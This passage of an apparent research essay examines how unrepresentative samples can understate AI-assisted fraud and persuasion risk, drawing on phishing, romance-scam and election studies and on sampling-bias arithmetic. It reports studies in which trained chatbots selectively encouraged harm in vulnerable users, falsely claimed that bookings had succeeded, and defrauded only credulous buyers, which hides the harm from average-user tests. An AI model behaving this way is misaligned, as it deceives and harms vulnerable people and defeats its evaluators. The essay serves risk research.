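The same arithmetic affected the American election experiment by Lin and colleagues, which asked participants how likely they were to vote. Among Harris supporters who weren't already certain to vote, talking to a pro-Harris rather than a pro-Trump chatbot raised the stated likelihood by 5.2 points. Among those who had already put it at 100%, the difference was 0.5 points. Older people tend to vote more regularly, so a simple comparison by age could make them look harder to persuade just because their answers had less room to move.

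Lin and colleagues searched more widely for differences with a *causal forest*, a machine-learning method that repeatedly divides participants into groups to find which characteristics best predict how strongly a treatment affects them. They included about twenty characteristics, such as age, income, education, trust in AI and everyday use of AI. In Canada, trust in AI was the most important, and the chatbots had larger effects on people who trusted AI more. In Poland, age was the most important, and the chatbots had smaller effects on older participants.

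The Polish result is evidence against the idea that older people are easier to sway, but fairly weak evidence that they are harder to sway. The researchers describe the analysis as exploratory, meaning not planned in advance. The ranking shows which characteristics were most useful to the method, not whether their effects were large, and a different characteristic ranked first in the other country. Older voters may also have firmer views about politicians than about an unfamiliar investment. The older participants had all joined an online panel, so they may not be typical of their age group.

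The Canadian result may not apply to fraud. People who distrust AI can discount a chatbot's messages only if they know a chatbot wrote them, and a fraudster will usually hide this. Someone who would dismiss advice from a machine might listen to the same advice from a chatbot posing as a bank employee.

### From opinions to payments

Coppock limits his claim to facts and arguments that favour a position. He excludes group cues, such as news that a party supports a bill, because these can move different groups in opposite directions. Much fraud also depends on who seems to be speaking. A message from a supposed grandson in jail contains little argument, and it works partly because the grandparent sends the money before ringing anyone else. Experiments on newspaper articles don't show whether people respond alike to such messages.

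Even if they did, equal changes in belief could produce very unequal numbers of victims. Suppose that people pay a fraudster once their trust passes some threshold, and that trust in each group follows a normal curve. In a cautious group the average person is two standard deviations below the threshold, and in a vulnerable group one. A message now raises everybody's trust by a tenth of a standard deviation, which is Coppock's typical effect:

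| People who pay, per 1,000 | Before the message | After the message | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious group | 23 | 29 | 6 |
| Vulnerable group | 159 | 184 | 25 |

The message moved both groups by the same amount, but it added four times as many victims in the vulnerable one. Coppock makes a similar point about surveys, where equal effects on an underlying attitude can appear as unequal effects on the measured answer. Harm can therefore be heavily concentrated even under persuasion in parallel, so his results are not evidence that everyone faces the same risk.

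### Why rare groups are hard to see

The groups in these studies are also very broad. "Over 60" puts a working accountant of 61 together with a widow of 88 who has begun to forget her appointments. If people like the widow respond very differently but make up a small part of the group, the group's average barely changes.

Coppock and colleagues acknowledge that their subgroups were small and their categories rough. They reply that larger samples would surely reveal differences, but that differences which take such large samples to find can't be very big. That is sound for groups such as men and women, who each make up about half of a sample. But even a big difference in a rare group can take a large sample to find, because few of the participants belong to that group.

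Suppose that half of the participants receive a message and the researchers want to know whether it affects one group more than everyone else. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference with a conventional significance test, they need roughly

*N* = 31 × σ² ÷ (*d*² × *q* × (1 − *q*)),

where σ is the standard deviation of the outcome, *d* is the difference between the two effects and *q* is the group's share of the sample. Take a difference of half a standard deviation, five times Coppock's typical effect:

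| Group's share of the sample | Participants needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 500 |
| 10% | 1,400 |
| 2% | 6,400 |
| 0.5% | 25,000 |

Most of the experiments described so far would thus miss a dramatic difference in a group that makes up one in 200 participants. In the national sample of 396 people, perhaps a third were in the oldest age band. If 6% of those had dementia, which is about the rate among people over 65 in Northern Ireland, the experiment included about eight people with dementia. About four of them saw the message, which is too few for any analysis to show much.

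This research found no large differences in susceptibility, which is good evidence about large groups of people who can answer a survey but almost no evidence about people with cognitive impairment.

### Phishing emails to older volunteers

Heiding and Lermen (2025), in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?*, tested something nearer to fraud. They sent AI-written phishing emails to 108 older volunteers in California, recruited through a large seniors' community in the south of the state and a seniors' computer club in the north. Each volunteer received one to three emails, and a web server recorded who opened the link, which led to a page that explained the study and asked some questions.

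Of the 108 people, 12 clicked, or 11% (95% confidence interval about 6% to 18%). The researchers sent 268 emails in all, so the rate per email was 4.5%. They describe the people who clicked as "compromised", but the study measured only clicks. Nobody had a chance to type in a password or send money, and some people who click on a bad link do neither.

The particular email seems to have mattered too. Eight of the 12 clicks came from the 91 emails written by one company's models, while the more than 70 emails written by two other companies' models got none. These numbers are too small to rank the models, especially as the emails also differed in other ways. But the 11% figure is a result for these particular emails as well as these particular people.

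Heiding and Lermen think the danger is greater than their result suggests. The volunteers knew they were in a study about email, and they received several odd messages within a few days, which may have put them on guard. Members of a computer club probably also know more about email than most people their age. But the volunteers might have opened links more freely because they expected harmless messages from researchers.

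One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician, who told the researchers about recently almost losing money in a real scam. The bank prevented the loss by declining the transaction. A single case proves little, but this one doesn't fit the stereotype that scam victims are uneducated.

The study had no younger participants, so it can't show whether age made any difference, and comparing it with a separate experiment isn't a reliable way to find out. *Evaluating Large Language Models' Capability to Launch Fully Automated Spear Phishing Campaigns* (2024), an earlier paper by Heiding and other colleagues, tested 101 participants who were reportedly younger. Of those who received fully AI-written emails, 54% clicked on the link. Comparing that figure with the 11% would suggest that older people are about five times harder to fool.

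But the emails were different. In the earlier experiment, an automated tool searched for information about each target, built a profile of that person's weak points and wrote an email to match. The older volunteers got emails from shared templates, such as an offer of free coffee at a charity event. The earlier experiment also had a control group that received arbitrary phishing emails, and 12% of that group clicked. Comparing that figure with the older volunteers' 11% would suggest that age makes no difference.

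Neither conclusion is justified. The 101 participants were spread over four groups, so if the groups were equal in size, 12% is three people out of 25, and the true rate could easily be anywhere from 4% to 30%. The studies also differed in recruitment, warnings, the number of emails per person and the year. The earlier experiment does show that the message matters a lot, because personal emails got more than four times as many clicks as arbitrary ones from people recruited in the same way. That difference is large enough to hide almost any effect of age.

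A fair comparison would send the same emails, at random, to younger and older people recruited in the same way. The phishing study of adults aged 18 to 90 came closer to this, and it found that susceptibility rose with age. So the best age comparison on phishing shows the opposite trend from the Polish election result. Both results can be true because spotting a false sender and resisting a political argument are different skills.

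Some researchers measure how suspicious people find phishing emails instead of whether they click on them. In *Context-Aware Spear Phishing* (2026), one group of participants rated how suspicious AI-written phishing emails seemed and another group rated real phishing emails, with two harmless emails mixed into each set. The researchers explain that testing personalised attacks directly on their targets raises serious ethical concerns. Ratings are safer, but people who are asked to judge an email are already looking for something wrong with it. Their ratings may show whether they can recognise a fraud, but are much weaker evidence of whether they would notice one when busy.

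Heiding and Lermen tested only email, and they list voice-based attacks among those they did not explore. This omission is important for the oldest people, because those over 80 lose far more to frauds that begin with a phone call than to those that begin on social media. An older person who has learned to distrust strange emails may have had no practice doubting a familiar voice.

### A week of conversation

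Most of these experiments last minutes, while the romance scams that cost victims their savings take weeks or months. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025) tried to get a little closer to that timescale in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*. They told 22 participants that they would text with two people for seven days. One was a human operator, and the other was a language model set up to text like a human.

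Participants reported more trust in the AI partner (p = 0.007). When the partners eventually made a request, 46% complied with the AI's and 18% with the human's. This 28-percentage-point gap is much larger than the effects in the political experiments, but in a study with 22 participants it reflects the choices of only a handful of people. Like any comparison between AI and human persuaders, it also depends on how good the human operators were.

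Each participant talked to both partners, which suits such a small study because a trusting person affects the results for both. This design makes the estimate of the AI's advantage more precise, but it doesn't show which participants came to trust the AI. To compare lonely participants with the others, the researchers would have had perhaps 11 people in each group.

The experiment covered the friendly stage of a romance scam and stopped before anyone asked for an investment. The friendly stage takes up most of the work. In one criminal operation in Myanmar with about 300 staff, 87% made contact with targets and built trust, while the rest included the senior people who took the money. But a person who does a small favour for a new friend may still refuse to send $50,000.

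### Lonely people, teenagers and people with mental illness

Scammers evidently believe that a target's loneliness helps them. Gressel and colleagues interviewed 145 people who had worked in or around scam compounds and found that operators look for signs of loneliness and eagerness for connection when deciding which conversations to continue. The operators' opinion deserves some weight because they have quotas to meet, but they never learn whether the people they dropped would have fallen for the scam.

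The Rush experiment found no detectable difference in loneliness between people who fell for the fake government agency and people who didn't. Both findings could be right. A romance scam offers daily company, while a call about a pension record offers none. Loneliness may do much more to keep people in a conversation than to make them believe a false statement. If so, it would mainly raise exposure, and a study that pays everyone to talk for ten minutes would miss its effect.

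Evidence on teenagers is even thinner. The large persuasion experiments admit only adults, so they have no results for people under 18. The closest substitute is the youngest band of adults, typically 18 to 39, but we can learn little about a 14-year-old from a 35-year-old parent. Financial loss is also a poor measure for teenagers, because most have little money to lose. A fraud study could rate them as low-risk and miss a chatbot that talks one of them into sending a photograph or keeping a secret from their parents.

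The evidence on people with mental illness is mostly individual cases. Press and clinical accounts describe people whose delusions grew during long conversations with chatbots, a pattern some writers call "AI psychosis". In many of these accounts, nobody had told the chatbot to persuade the user of anything, but for days or weeks it went along with what the user already believed. An experiment that measures how far a chatbot can move someone towards an assigned opinion wouldn't detect this, because here the opinion comes from the user.

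Such cases can't show how often harm occurs, since nobody knows how many people with the same illness used chatbots just as heavily and came to no harm. It also isn't always clear whether heavy chatbot use made someone unwell or whether becoming unwell led them to sleep less, withdraw from friends and spend more time with a chatbot. Experiments could in principle separate these explanations, but Sabour and colleagues, whose manipulation study came closest to the subject, accepted only people who reported no mental illness.

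## What changes when an attacker or a model can choose its targets?

Most persuasion experiments assign people to the chatbot at random, so their average result describes an attempt to persuade everyone. But fraudsters look for the people most likely to pay, and the average can badly understate how often they succeed with those people.

Take 1,000 people, of whom 950 have a 1% chance of paying a particular fraudster and 50 have a 40% chance. The average is about 3%. A fraudster with time for 50 conversations who picks people at random can expect one or two victims. If he can recognise the 50, he can expect 20, although nobody has become any easier to deceive. In general,

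success rate among targets = *p̄* + Cov(*w*, *p*) ÷ *w̄*,

where *p* is a person's susceptibility, *w* is the chance that the fraudster pursues that person, and the bars mark averages over the population. The covariance measures how closely *w* and *p* go together, and it is zero for a fraudster who chooses blindly. A perfectly representative experiment estimates *p̄* but not the covariance, which depends on what the fraudster can find out about people.

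### Why an implausible message can pay

Herley (2012), in *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, proposed that some fraudsters find susceptible people by writing unconvincing emails. On a website that collected scam emails, 51% of the messages mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries. By then the story of the stolen African millions was a standing joke, and naming almost any other country would have drawn more replies.

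Herley explains this by the cost of labour. Sending an email costs almost nothing, but everyone who replies needs a long correspondence, and that time is wasted if they see through the story or refuse at the last step, as many do. An absurd opening puts most of these people off, so the few who still reply are much more likely to pay.

He calls people who would pay if pursued *viable*. This takes more than gullibility, since they also need money and a way to send it. If a share *d* of *N* people is viable, each success brings a net gain *G* and each false lead costs *C*, then pursuing everyone earns

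profit = *N* × [*d* × *G* − (1 − *d*) × *C*],

which is positive only if *d* > *C* ÷ (*G* + *C*). When 1% of people are viable, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of a false lead.

The next table uses invented numbers to compare two emails sent to the same list. Each success brings in $1,000. Each false lead costs $50 if a person handles the conversation and $5 if software does.

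| | Replies | Would pay | Profit at $50 per false lead | Profit at $5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible email | 1,000 | 20 | −$29,000 | $15,100 |
| Crude email | 50 | 10 | $8,000 | $9,800 |

At $50, only the crude email makes money, even though it loses half of the people who would have paid.

Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* points out that Herley had no data on which emails succeed. Perhaps beginners copy an easy, familiar format and mostly fail, while a few fraudsters with better stories earn more. Herley's model shows that a crude message can be the profitable choice, but not that fraudsters write crude messages for this reason.

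There is better evidence that fraudsters limit the time they spend on unpromising targets. Former workers in scam compounds told Gressel and colleagues that they had to learn a target's job, family background and investment experience in the first few conversations, and that the team then decided whether to continue. The teams dropped people who had little money, rarely replied or kept expressing doubts. However, these workers screened people by talking to them rather than with an absurd opening.

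### What cheap conversation does to the model

In the example, the plausible email becomes the better choice once a false lead costs less than about $10.60. At $5, the fraudster switches to it, and the number of victims doubles from 10 to 20. The ten new victims would have ignored the crude email, so the typical victim is less gullible than before.

In Herley's full model, the fraudster gives every person a score and pursues everyone who scores above the most profitable cut-off. The scores are imperfect. In his main example, a randomly chosen viable person outscores a randomly chosen non-viable one 90% of the time. The first two rows below are Herley's results, and the last two extend his calculation to cases where pursuing a non-viable person costs less.

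| Viable share of population | Gain ÷ cost of a false lead | Viable people pursued | Other people pursued |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9 | 82% | 18% |
| 1% | 9 | 34% | 1.3% |
| 1% | 90 | 80% | 17% |
| 1% | 900 | 98% | 62% |

When viable people are rare, the fraudster has to be choosy, and most viable people escape. In a population of 100,000 with 1,000 viable people, cutting the cost of a false lead by 90% raises the number of victims from 340 to about 800. The share of conversations that end in payment falls from 21% to 5%, because the fraudster now talks to many more people who won't pay. The success rate per conversation can therefore fall even as harm increases greatly.

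When conversation is cheap, smaller sums also become worth stealing. A fraudster who spends $50 of labour to steal $30 loses money, but software might do the same work for less than $30. People who have little money, or who speak a language that few fraudsters know, would then lose some of the protection they had because defrauding them was unprofitable.

AI could also make fraudsters better at choosing targets. *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models* (2021) anticipated that a system that could sustain a conversation for several rounds might identify gullible respondents automatically. In Herley's model, better targeting also produces more victims. If one person in 1,000 is viable and a success brings in ten times what a false lead costs, a fraudster whose scores are right 90% of the time pursues only about 5% of viable people. With scores that are right 99% of the time, he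 pursues 59%.

Herley doubted that fraudsters could reach such accuracy when victims are rare, because they would need many past victims to learn from and would struggle to find them without already having good scores. Automation may reduce this problem, since an attacker who can run thousands of conversations collects examples of successful ones even if most fail.

The two effects can occur in the same operation. In the compounds that Gressel and colleagues studied, senior staff take the money, and their time would stay expensive even if AI did all the earlier talking. A syndicate might then use AI to open conversations with almost anyone and pass only the most promising targets to the senior staff.

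### Evidence of wider reach

The fall in costs seems to be recent. Insiders interviewed in late 2024 and 2025 said that trafficked labour was still cheaper than paying for access to a language model. But *Cheap Date?* (Francis, Bright and Gallacher, December 2026) estimated that moderately sized open-source models could cut the cost of a romance scam by more than 90% compared with human labour. The paper tested this in a synthetic online environment, where the safeguards of the most advanced models held up and very small models weren't capable enough to run the scam on their own.

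*I Do Intend to Deliver* (Squire, 2026) measured the cost of a simpler fraud, in which a seller offers free garden furniture and asks for a $70 delivery fee in advance. Ten language models each played both seller and buyer in 120 conversations, and the simulated buyer paid in 737 of the 1,200. Generating both sides of the conversations cost at most $18 in total, or about 1.5 cents per conversation. By Herley's condition, a seller with those costs would break even if one buyer in roughly 4,700 paid. A real fraudster would also need marketplace and payment accounts, which Squire did not include and which might well cost more than the conversations.

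Reports of actual scams show how many people an operation can now approach. *Four days to make victims fall in love* (Kinetz, 2026), an Associated Press investigation, describes Safeer Mohammed Koorimannil, a man trafficked to a scam centre in Myanmar. Using software built with American AI models, he targeted about 50,000 people in at least 17 countries in one month, including a sheep farmer in Kyrgyzstan and a security guard in Poland. *Artificial intelligence dating scams move beyond fake profiles to entire fake apps*, by the Utah broadcaster KSL, reports Anthropic's finding that more than 4,700 AI personas had interacted with 25,000 people. These numbers measure exposure, and they don't show how many people paid or whether a human operation would have reached the same people.

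Figures from the British bank Lloyds are consistent with a wider pool of victims. According to SmarterArticles' *Romance Fraud Targets Gen Z* (2026), romance scam reports to the bank rose 24% in the year to August 2026, and 59% among customers aged 18 to 24. People over 65 still accounted for 55% of the money lost. AI may have had nothing to do with the increase, since young people could have become more willing to report fraud, or fraudsters could have moved to the apps young people use.

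There is also evidence against a rapid change. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (2026), a study of cybercriminals' forum discussions, found that automated romance fraud still needed a lot of human review. Some forum members argued that a market flooded with automated chat made real human contact more valuable. Forum members may not be typical of large syndicates, but their experience suggests that a false lead takes up human time as well as the money spent generating text.

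### Evidence of sharper targeting

It is much less clear that AI has helped fraudsters choose better targets. They can screen targets and return to earlier victims without it. Every worker interviewed about AI in late 2024 and 2025 used ChatGPT, but mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. Any improvement in screening would be hard to measure, because nobody learns whether the people fraudsters drop would have paid.

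Fraudsters may soon have a new reason to screen their targets, which is to avoid decoys. Herley suggested wasting fraudsters' time with plausible people who would never pay, and defenders can now automate this with AI agents that pose as victims. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (2026) treats the result as an arms race in which fraudsters automate their screening to tell decoys from real people. If decoys became common enough, screening could remain worthwhile even if each conversation cost only a few cents. Fraudsters looking for decoys might also get better at recognising hesitation, confusion or loneliness, though this is speculation.

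The clearest experimental evidence of selective treatment doesn't involve fraudsters at all.

### A model that learned whom to mislead

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, studied what happens when a developer trains a chatbot to earn its users' approval. They started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model from Meta that already had safety training. Another language model played the users and rated the chatbot's replies. They then trained the chatbot towards the best-rated replies and away from the worst, and repeated this until the ratings stopped improving.

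In one set of conversations, simulated users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation such as drug use, theft or violence. At first, all the users rewarded the chatbot for encouraging them. The chatbot had almost always answered responsibly before training, but within a few rounds of training it was encouraging them.

Williams and colleagues then made the users more realistic. Most now gave higher ratings to sound advice, and only a small minority, whom the researchers call "gameable", still rewarded encouragement. The chatbot saw a short background note on each user, describing gameable users as easily convinced or overdependent on the chatbot and the others as independent. Even when only 2% of users were gameable, the chatbot learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else appropriate advice.

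The model treated the two groups differently because doing so earned the highest total rating, and the notes made this possible. Nobody had instructed it to look for vulnerable people. The result also held in a further test with different cues, so it did not depend on notes that called anyone gullible.

Gameable users differ somewhat from susceptible ones. The users in this experiment already wanted to do something harmful and rewarded the chatbot for agreeing, so the experiment didn't measure whether the chatbot could change anybody's mind. They were also simulated, and real vulnerable people may be harder to recognise or may rate chatbots differently. The experiment does show that ordinary training can make a chatbot selectively harmful if a recognisable minority of users rewards the harmful behaviour. Harmful behaviour also emerged when Williams and colleagues trained models from Google's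 Gemma 2 family, including one with 27 billion parameters.

Adding conventional safety data to the training did little to reduce the harmful advice, even when it made up three-quarters of the data. Having another model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped, but it backfired in a test where the chatbot's attempts to book tickets failed. The chatbot learned to talk users out of booking, whereas without the filter it had learned to claim that the booking had succeeded.

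### What a test on average users can miss

The chatbot trained with 2% gameable users scored the same as the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. Nothing in those tests identified a user as one of the 2%, so they did not trigger the chatbot's bad behavior, and adding more questions of the same kind would not have helped.

A test on real people could fail in the same way. Among 200 randomly chosen users, about four would belong to the 2%. If the model harmed all four and nobody else, an evaluator would see a 2% rate of bad conversations and might attribute it to scoring errors. If recruitment had excluded such people, the rate would be zero.

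Evidence that people respond alike to the same message isn't reassuring here, because the model doesn't send everyone the same message. Two users might be equally susceptible to encouragement, but the model might encourage only one of them.

Part of this concern has since come up in a real product. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew a GPT-4o update that had made the model excessively flattering. The company later said that a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings had probably contributed, and that its tests before release had generally looked good. Because the flattery was widespread, the episode supports the concern about training on approval but not the finding about a targeted minority.

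Squire's 2026 furniture experiment offers more direct evidence that a model's conduct can depend on who it is talking to, although the buyers were again simulated. Each model was tested with four kinds of buyer, from credulous to guarded. Some differences protected the buyer. Meta's Muse Spark broke off to warn cautious buyers in 16 of 30 conversations, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 took money from credulous buyers less often than from cautious ones.

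OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol Pro showed the opposite pattern. When guarded buyers objected to paying a stranger in advance, it agreed to payment on delivery in 29 of 30 conversations, and it never got money from them in advance. The other three kinds of buyer paid in advance in all 90 of their conversations, so a test with only guarded buyers would have found no harm.

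## How far can the choice of sample move a risk estimate?

A study that recruits too few people of one kind gets the wrong average if those people respond differently from everyone else. The size of the error depends on how many of them are missing and how differently they respond.

Divide the population into groups. Let π be a group's share of the population, *s* its share of the sample, and τ the average result for people in that group. The result can be the share who comply, the money they lose or the uplift from AI. With Σ meaning a sum over all the groups,

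average in the population = Σ πτ

average in the sample = Σ *s*τ

and the difference between the two is

bias = Σ (*s* − π)τ.

*Using Auxiliary Data to Boost Precision in the Analysis of A/B Tests* (Sales, Gagnon-Bartsch and colleagues, 2023), a paper about experiments on an online learning platform, derives the bias for two groups. It simplifies to (*s*₁ − π₁) × (τ₁ − τ₂), which is how badly the sample misrepresents the first group times how differently the two groups respond. If either factor is zero, there is no bias. Coppock's view that people respond alike implies that the second factor is small, while researchers who match their samples to a census try to shrink the first.

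A sample can also be unrepresentative without biasing the estimate. According to *A Review of Generalizability and Transportability* (2021), this kind of bias arises only if people's chance of enrolling is correlated with how the treatment affects them. Too many left-handed participants would not bias an estimate of deception risk unless left-handers were unusually easy or hard to deceive. Recruitment for online studies is worrying because it may screen out the susceptible people a fraudster would seek out.

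The formula also requires the participants from each group to be typical of it. If their average result is τ′ instead of the group's τ, the bias gains a second term, Σ *s*(τ′ − τ). Recruiting the right number of 80-year-olds removes the first term but leaves the second.

### An invented example

Suppose a fraudster calls people from three groups, and an evaluator tests the same script on a sample with too few people from the second group and none from the third. All the numbers are invented.

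| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of population | 85% | 12% | 3% |
| Share of sample | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Share who comply | 2% | 6% | 20% |
| Loss per victim | $500 | $2,000 | $20,000 |

In the population, 3.0% of people comply. The sample gives 2.2%. In percentage points, the bias is

(0.96 − 0.85) × 2 + (0.04 − 0.12) × 6 + (0 − 0.03) × 20 = −0.86.

The error is much larger if τ is the money lost per person contacted. The same sample then gives $14, when the true figure is $143. Group 3 makes up 3% of the people, 20% of the victims and 84% of the losses, so leaving it out changes the estimated victim rate only slightly but makes the estimated loss far too low. In real fraud, too, a small share of victims loses most of the money.

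The error is larger still if the fraudster can choose his targets. If he contacts only people in Group 3, he succeeds 20% of the time, nine times the rate estimated from the sample, and takes $4,000 per person contacted.

Weighting Groups 1 and 2 to their correct proportions raises the estimates only to 2.5% and $24. If the evaluator recruits the right number of people from Group 3, but the volunteers are sharper than the rest of the group and comply only 8% of the time, she gets 2.7% and a loss of $71, still half the true loss.

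A small group missing from the sample can change the compliance rate only by a limited amount. If nobody in Group 3 complied, the true rate would be 2.4%, and if everybody did, it would be 5.4%. The loss per person contacted has no such limit, because it also depends on how much money the missing people have. If everyone in Group 3 complied, that loss would be $623, and it would double if they had twice as much to lose.

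No analysis of Groups 1 and 2 could reveal that Group 3 complies 20% of the time. *Assessing External Validity Over Worst-case Subpopulations* (2020) develops a method for judging how well a result might hold up in the least favourable part of a population, and similarly notes that the method can give meaningful guarantees only if the study includes varied groups.

### Susceptibility and uplift can point to different people

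Testing the most susceptible people evaluators can find would be a good way to measure how much harm a fraud could do, but it could give a poor estimate of how much AI adds to that harm.

Suppose a human fraudster succeeds with 20% of a frail group and 1% of everyone else, and AI raises these rates to 24% and 5%.

| | Human fraudster | With AI | Difference | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frail group | 20% | 24% | 4 points | 1.2 |
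| Everyone else | 1% | 5% | 4 points | 5 |

The absolute gain is the same in both groups. But an evaluator who tested only the frail group would report that AI makes fraud 1.2 times as successful and miss that it makes fraud five times as successful against everyone else. If the frail group is 3% of the population, AI adds about 40 victims for every 1,000 people contacted, and 39 of them are outside the frail group.

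Counting dollars lost instead of victims could still give the opposite result. If frail victims lose $20,000 each and the others $500, the one extra frail victim per 1,000 loses more than the other 39 combined.

The ratio may be low among very susceptible people, because someone who believes almost any caller will already fall for a clumsy script, so a better one adds little. If 90% of a group already comply, AI can add at most 10 percentage points. But in other kinds of fraud, AI might add the most for susceptible people, for example by giving a lonely person a patient companion for months. None of the experiments described so far measured AI's uplift among people with cognitive impairment, so we don't know which pattern is more common.

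Real results also look different depending on whether uplift is expressed as a difference or a ratio. In Google DeepMind's study, the manipulative chatbot was more effective than the cards at getting people to commit money, by 10 points in finance and 2.6 points in policy. The difference is about four times as large in finance, but the ratio of the chatbot's result to the cards' is 1.2 in both.

The choice of attackers raises the same problem. According to *STREAM (ChemBio)*, practical constraints may lead organisations to use their own employees in uplift studies, and employees of AI companies may be more technically skilled than many of the people who might misuse a model. Skilled people gain less from help, so such a study could understate how much AI helps a beginner.

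Uplift is also sensitive to small differences between samples, because it compares two results that may come from different people. In *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose*, Chen, Kalla and colleagues (2025) found that a campaign video against a higher minimum wage moved 9.7% of Prolific participants to its side. In *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) compared this video with newer chatbots, which they had tested on other Prolific workers. When they reweighted the video's results to match the new participants, its effect fell to 5.9 points. The chatbots' average effect was 13.6 points, so their advantage over the video was 3.9 points before the reweighting and 7.7 after it.

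The two samples came from the same platform and differed little on the ten characteristics that the researchers compared. Some of the change may be noise, since the video's original effect had a standard error of 1.6 points. Weights don't always matter this much. For example, they hardly changed Hackenburg and colleagues' 2025 results.

### Why a study may overstate the risk

The bias formula treats each group's response as fixed, but a laboratory setting can change that response. Several features of persuasion studies probably make people look easier to influence than they are in ordinary life.

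Forced attention is the most important factor. Chen and colleagues ran a Meta advertisement offering people $1 to talk to a chatbot. Of the 8,253 people who saw it, 73 (0.9%) sent the chatbot at least two messages. On Prolific, a site that recruits paid study participants, people have the conversation because it is their job. The researchers also found signs in the transcripts that Prolific participants were more persuadable or more willing to engage than those who came through Meta.

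Twelve academics and campaign professionals estimated how much of a video's effect in a survey experiment would remain if it ran as an advertisement on YouTube. Their estimates ranged from 1% to 60%, with a median of 14%. These are informed guesses, useful mainly for showing how little the experts agree.

Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, measured the gap directly. They built a chatbot and recruited 3,160 registered voters from California, Florida and South Dakota to use it for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed the chatbot to argue against some participants' views on universal basic income, a regular cash payment to everyone, but only when a conversation offered a natural opening. The other participants kept the ordinary chatbot, and some of them had a single, openly persuasive conversation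 about basic income at the end.

Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved people's views by 0.034 standard deviations, about a tenth of the 0.36 produced by a single open conversation. In a hypothetical vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the secret persuasion would shift the result by 1 percentage point and the open conversation would shift it by 21.

Lack of exposure explains part of this gap. The secretly instructed chatbot brought up basic income in only about 3.4% of conversations, and 40% of the participants assigned to it never saw the subject mentioned, even though the researchers had added features to encourage talk about the economy. But when Velez and colleagues adjusted for this, the effect only doubled, to 0.068. The arguments were also shorter, with a median of 54 words per conversation in sentences that named basic income, compared with 212 in the open chat. The effect may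 also have faded, since it seemed larger among people who had a chance to have such a conversation in the day before the final survey.

All of these participants came from the same pool, so the tenfold gap shows how much the setting matters. The sample may matter too. One open conversation about basic income moved the registered voters' views by 0.36 standard deviations. In an earlier test on Prolific, such a conversation moved views by 0.56 with one of the chatbot's two models and by 0.82 with the other. The two tests differed in other ways, so the participants may not explain the larger effects. The voters were hardly typical either, because the researchers invited nearly 5 million people and only 4,423 enrolled.

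Dividing every estimate of fraud risk by ten would be a mistake, because the experiment represents a company that quietly steers its own users and has to wait for an opportunity. A fraudster starts the conversation and can talk about money from the first day. He still loses most people at the start, as in the fake-agency experiment.

Low stakes probably inflate compliance too. Akbulut and colleagues told British and American participants in DeepMind's finance experiment that a bad result would cost them half of the £1 or $1 they staked. People may risk 50 cents on advice they would check carefully if $20,000 were at stake. But low stakes also remove the panic that some frauds rely on, so an experiment could underestimate how well those frauds work.

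Participants may also say what they think the researchers want to hear. They rated the open conversation about basic income 1.55 standard deviations higher than a neutral chat on intent to persuade, so they could easily have guessed what that was. The general evidence on this problem is fairly reassuring, though. Mummolo and Peterson (2019), in *Demand effects in survey experiments*, repeated five political science experiments with more than 12,000 people and told some of them what the researchers expected to find. This did not change the results, and even paying people to confirm the expectation had no consistent effect.

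The blog post *Hey participants in survey experiments aren't paying attention* (2019) discusses another possible explanation for that result, that participants ignore such hints because they aren't paying attention. If so, they may also ignore some of the persuasion, which would make its effect look too small. Mummolo and Peterson's experiments also predate persuasive chatbots, and people may find it harder to disappoint a polite chatbot after ten minutes of conversation than to ignore a line in a questionnaire.

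Researchers can measure how far participants would go to please them. In *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2017) deliberately pressured participants to behave as the experimenter wished, and used the responses to set plausible limits on how they would have behaved without that pressure. *How Serious Are Experimenter Demand Effects?* concludes that good design normally deals with the problem, and that such limits work well where doubts remain.

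Sales and colleagues point out that bias within an experiment and bias from its sample add together and may partly cancel, although it is hard to know when they do. Suppose that in the invented example the laboratory setting raises everyone's compliance by 40%. The sample then gives the correct compliance rate, 3.0%, but its estimate of the loss rises only from $14 to $20, a seventh of the true figure. An evaluator who checked only the compliance rate against real data would wrongly conclude that the study was accurate.

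### When the sample changes which model looks worse

Evaluators often care less about the exact rate than about which of two models is more dangerous. A biased sample can still show this correctly. If one model deceives a larger share of people than the other in every group, it will have the higher deception rate in any sample, as long as both models are tested on the same mix of people.

Changing the sample can reverse the ranking of two models only if each does better than the other with at least one group. We can add a second model to the example of the three invented groups. It argues slightly better than the first but usually stops when a person seems confused. It gets 2.5% of Group 1 to comply, 6% of Group 2 and only 2% of Group 3.

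| | Compliance in sample | True compliance | Loss in sample | True loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First model | 2.2% | 3.0% | $14 | $143 |
| Second model | 2.6% | 2.9% | $17 | $37 |

The second model looks more dangerous on both measures in the sample, but in the population the first model deceives slightly more people and takes almost four times as much money.

People of different ages prefer different models. In *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs* (Petrova, Gordon and Blindow, 2026), 23,404 people from Prolific compared pairs of models in conversations on subjects they chose. Among those aged 18 to 34, Mistral's Magistral came first in the US and second in the UK. Among people over 55, it came fifth in the US and tenth in the UK, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first in both countries. On average, a model's rank in an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, out of 28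 models. The shifts by ethnicity and politics were about half as large.

Some of this movement means little, because many models scored so closely that small differences could change their order. Liking a model is also different from being deceived by it. But the results show that an overall ranking can hide a real disagreement between young and old, even among people recruited through the same platform.

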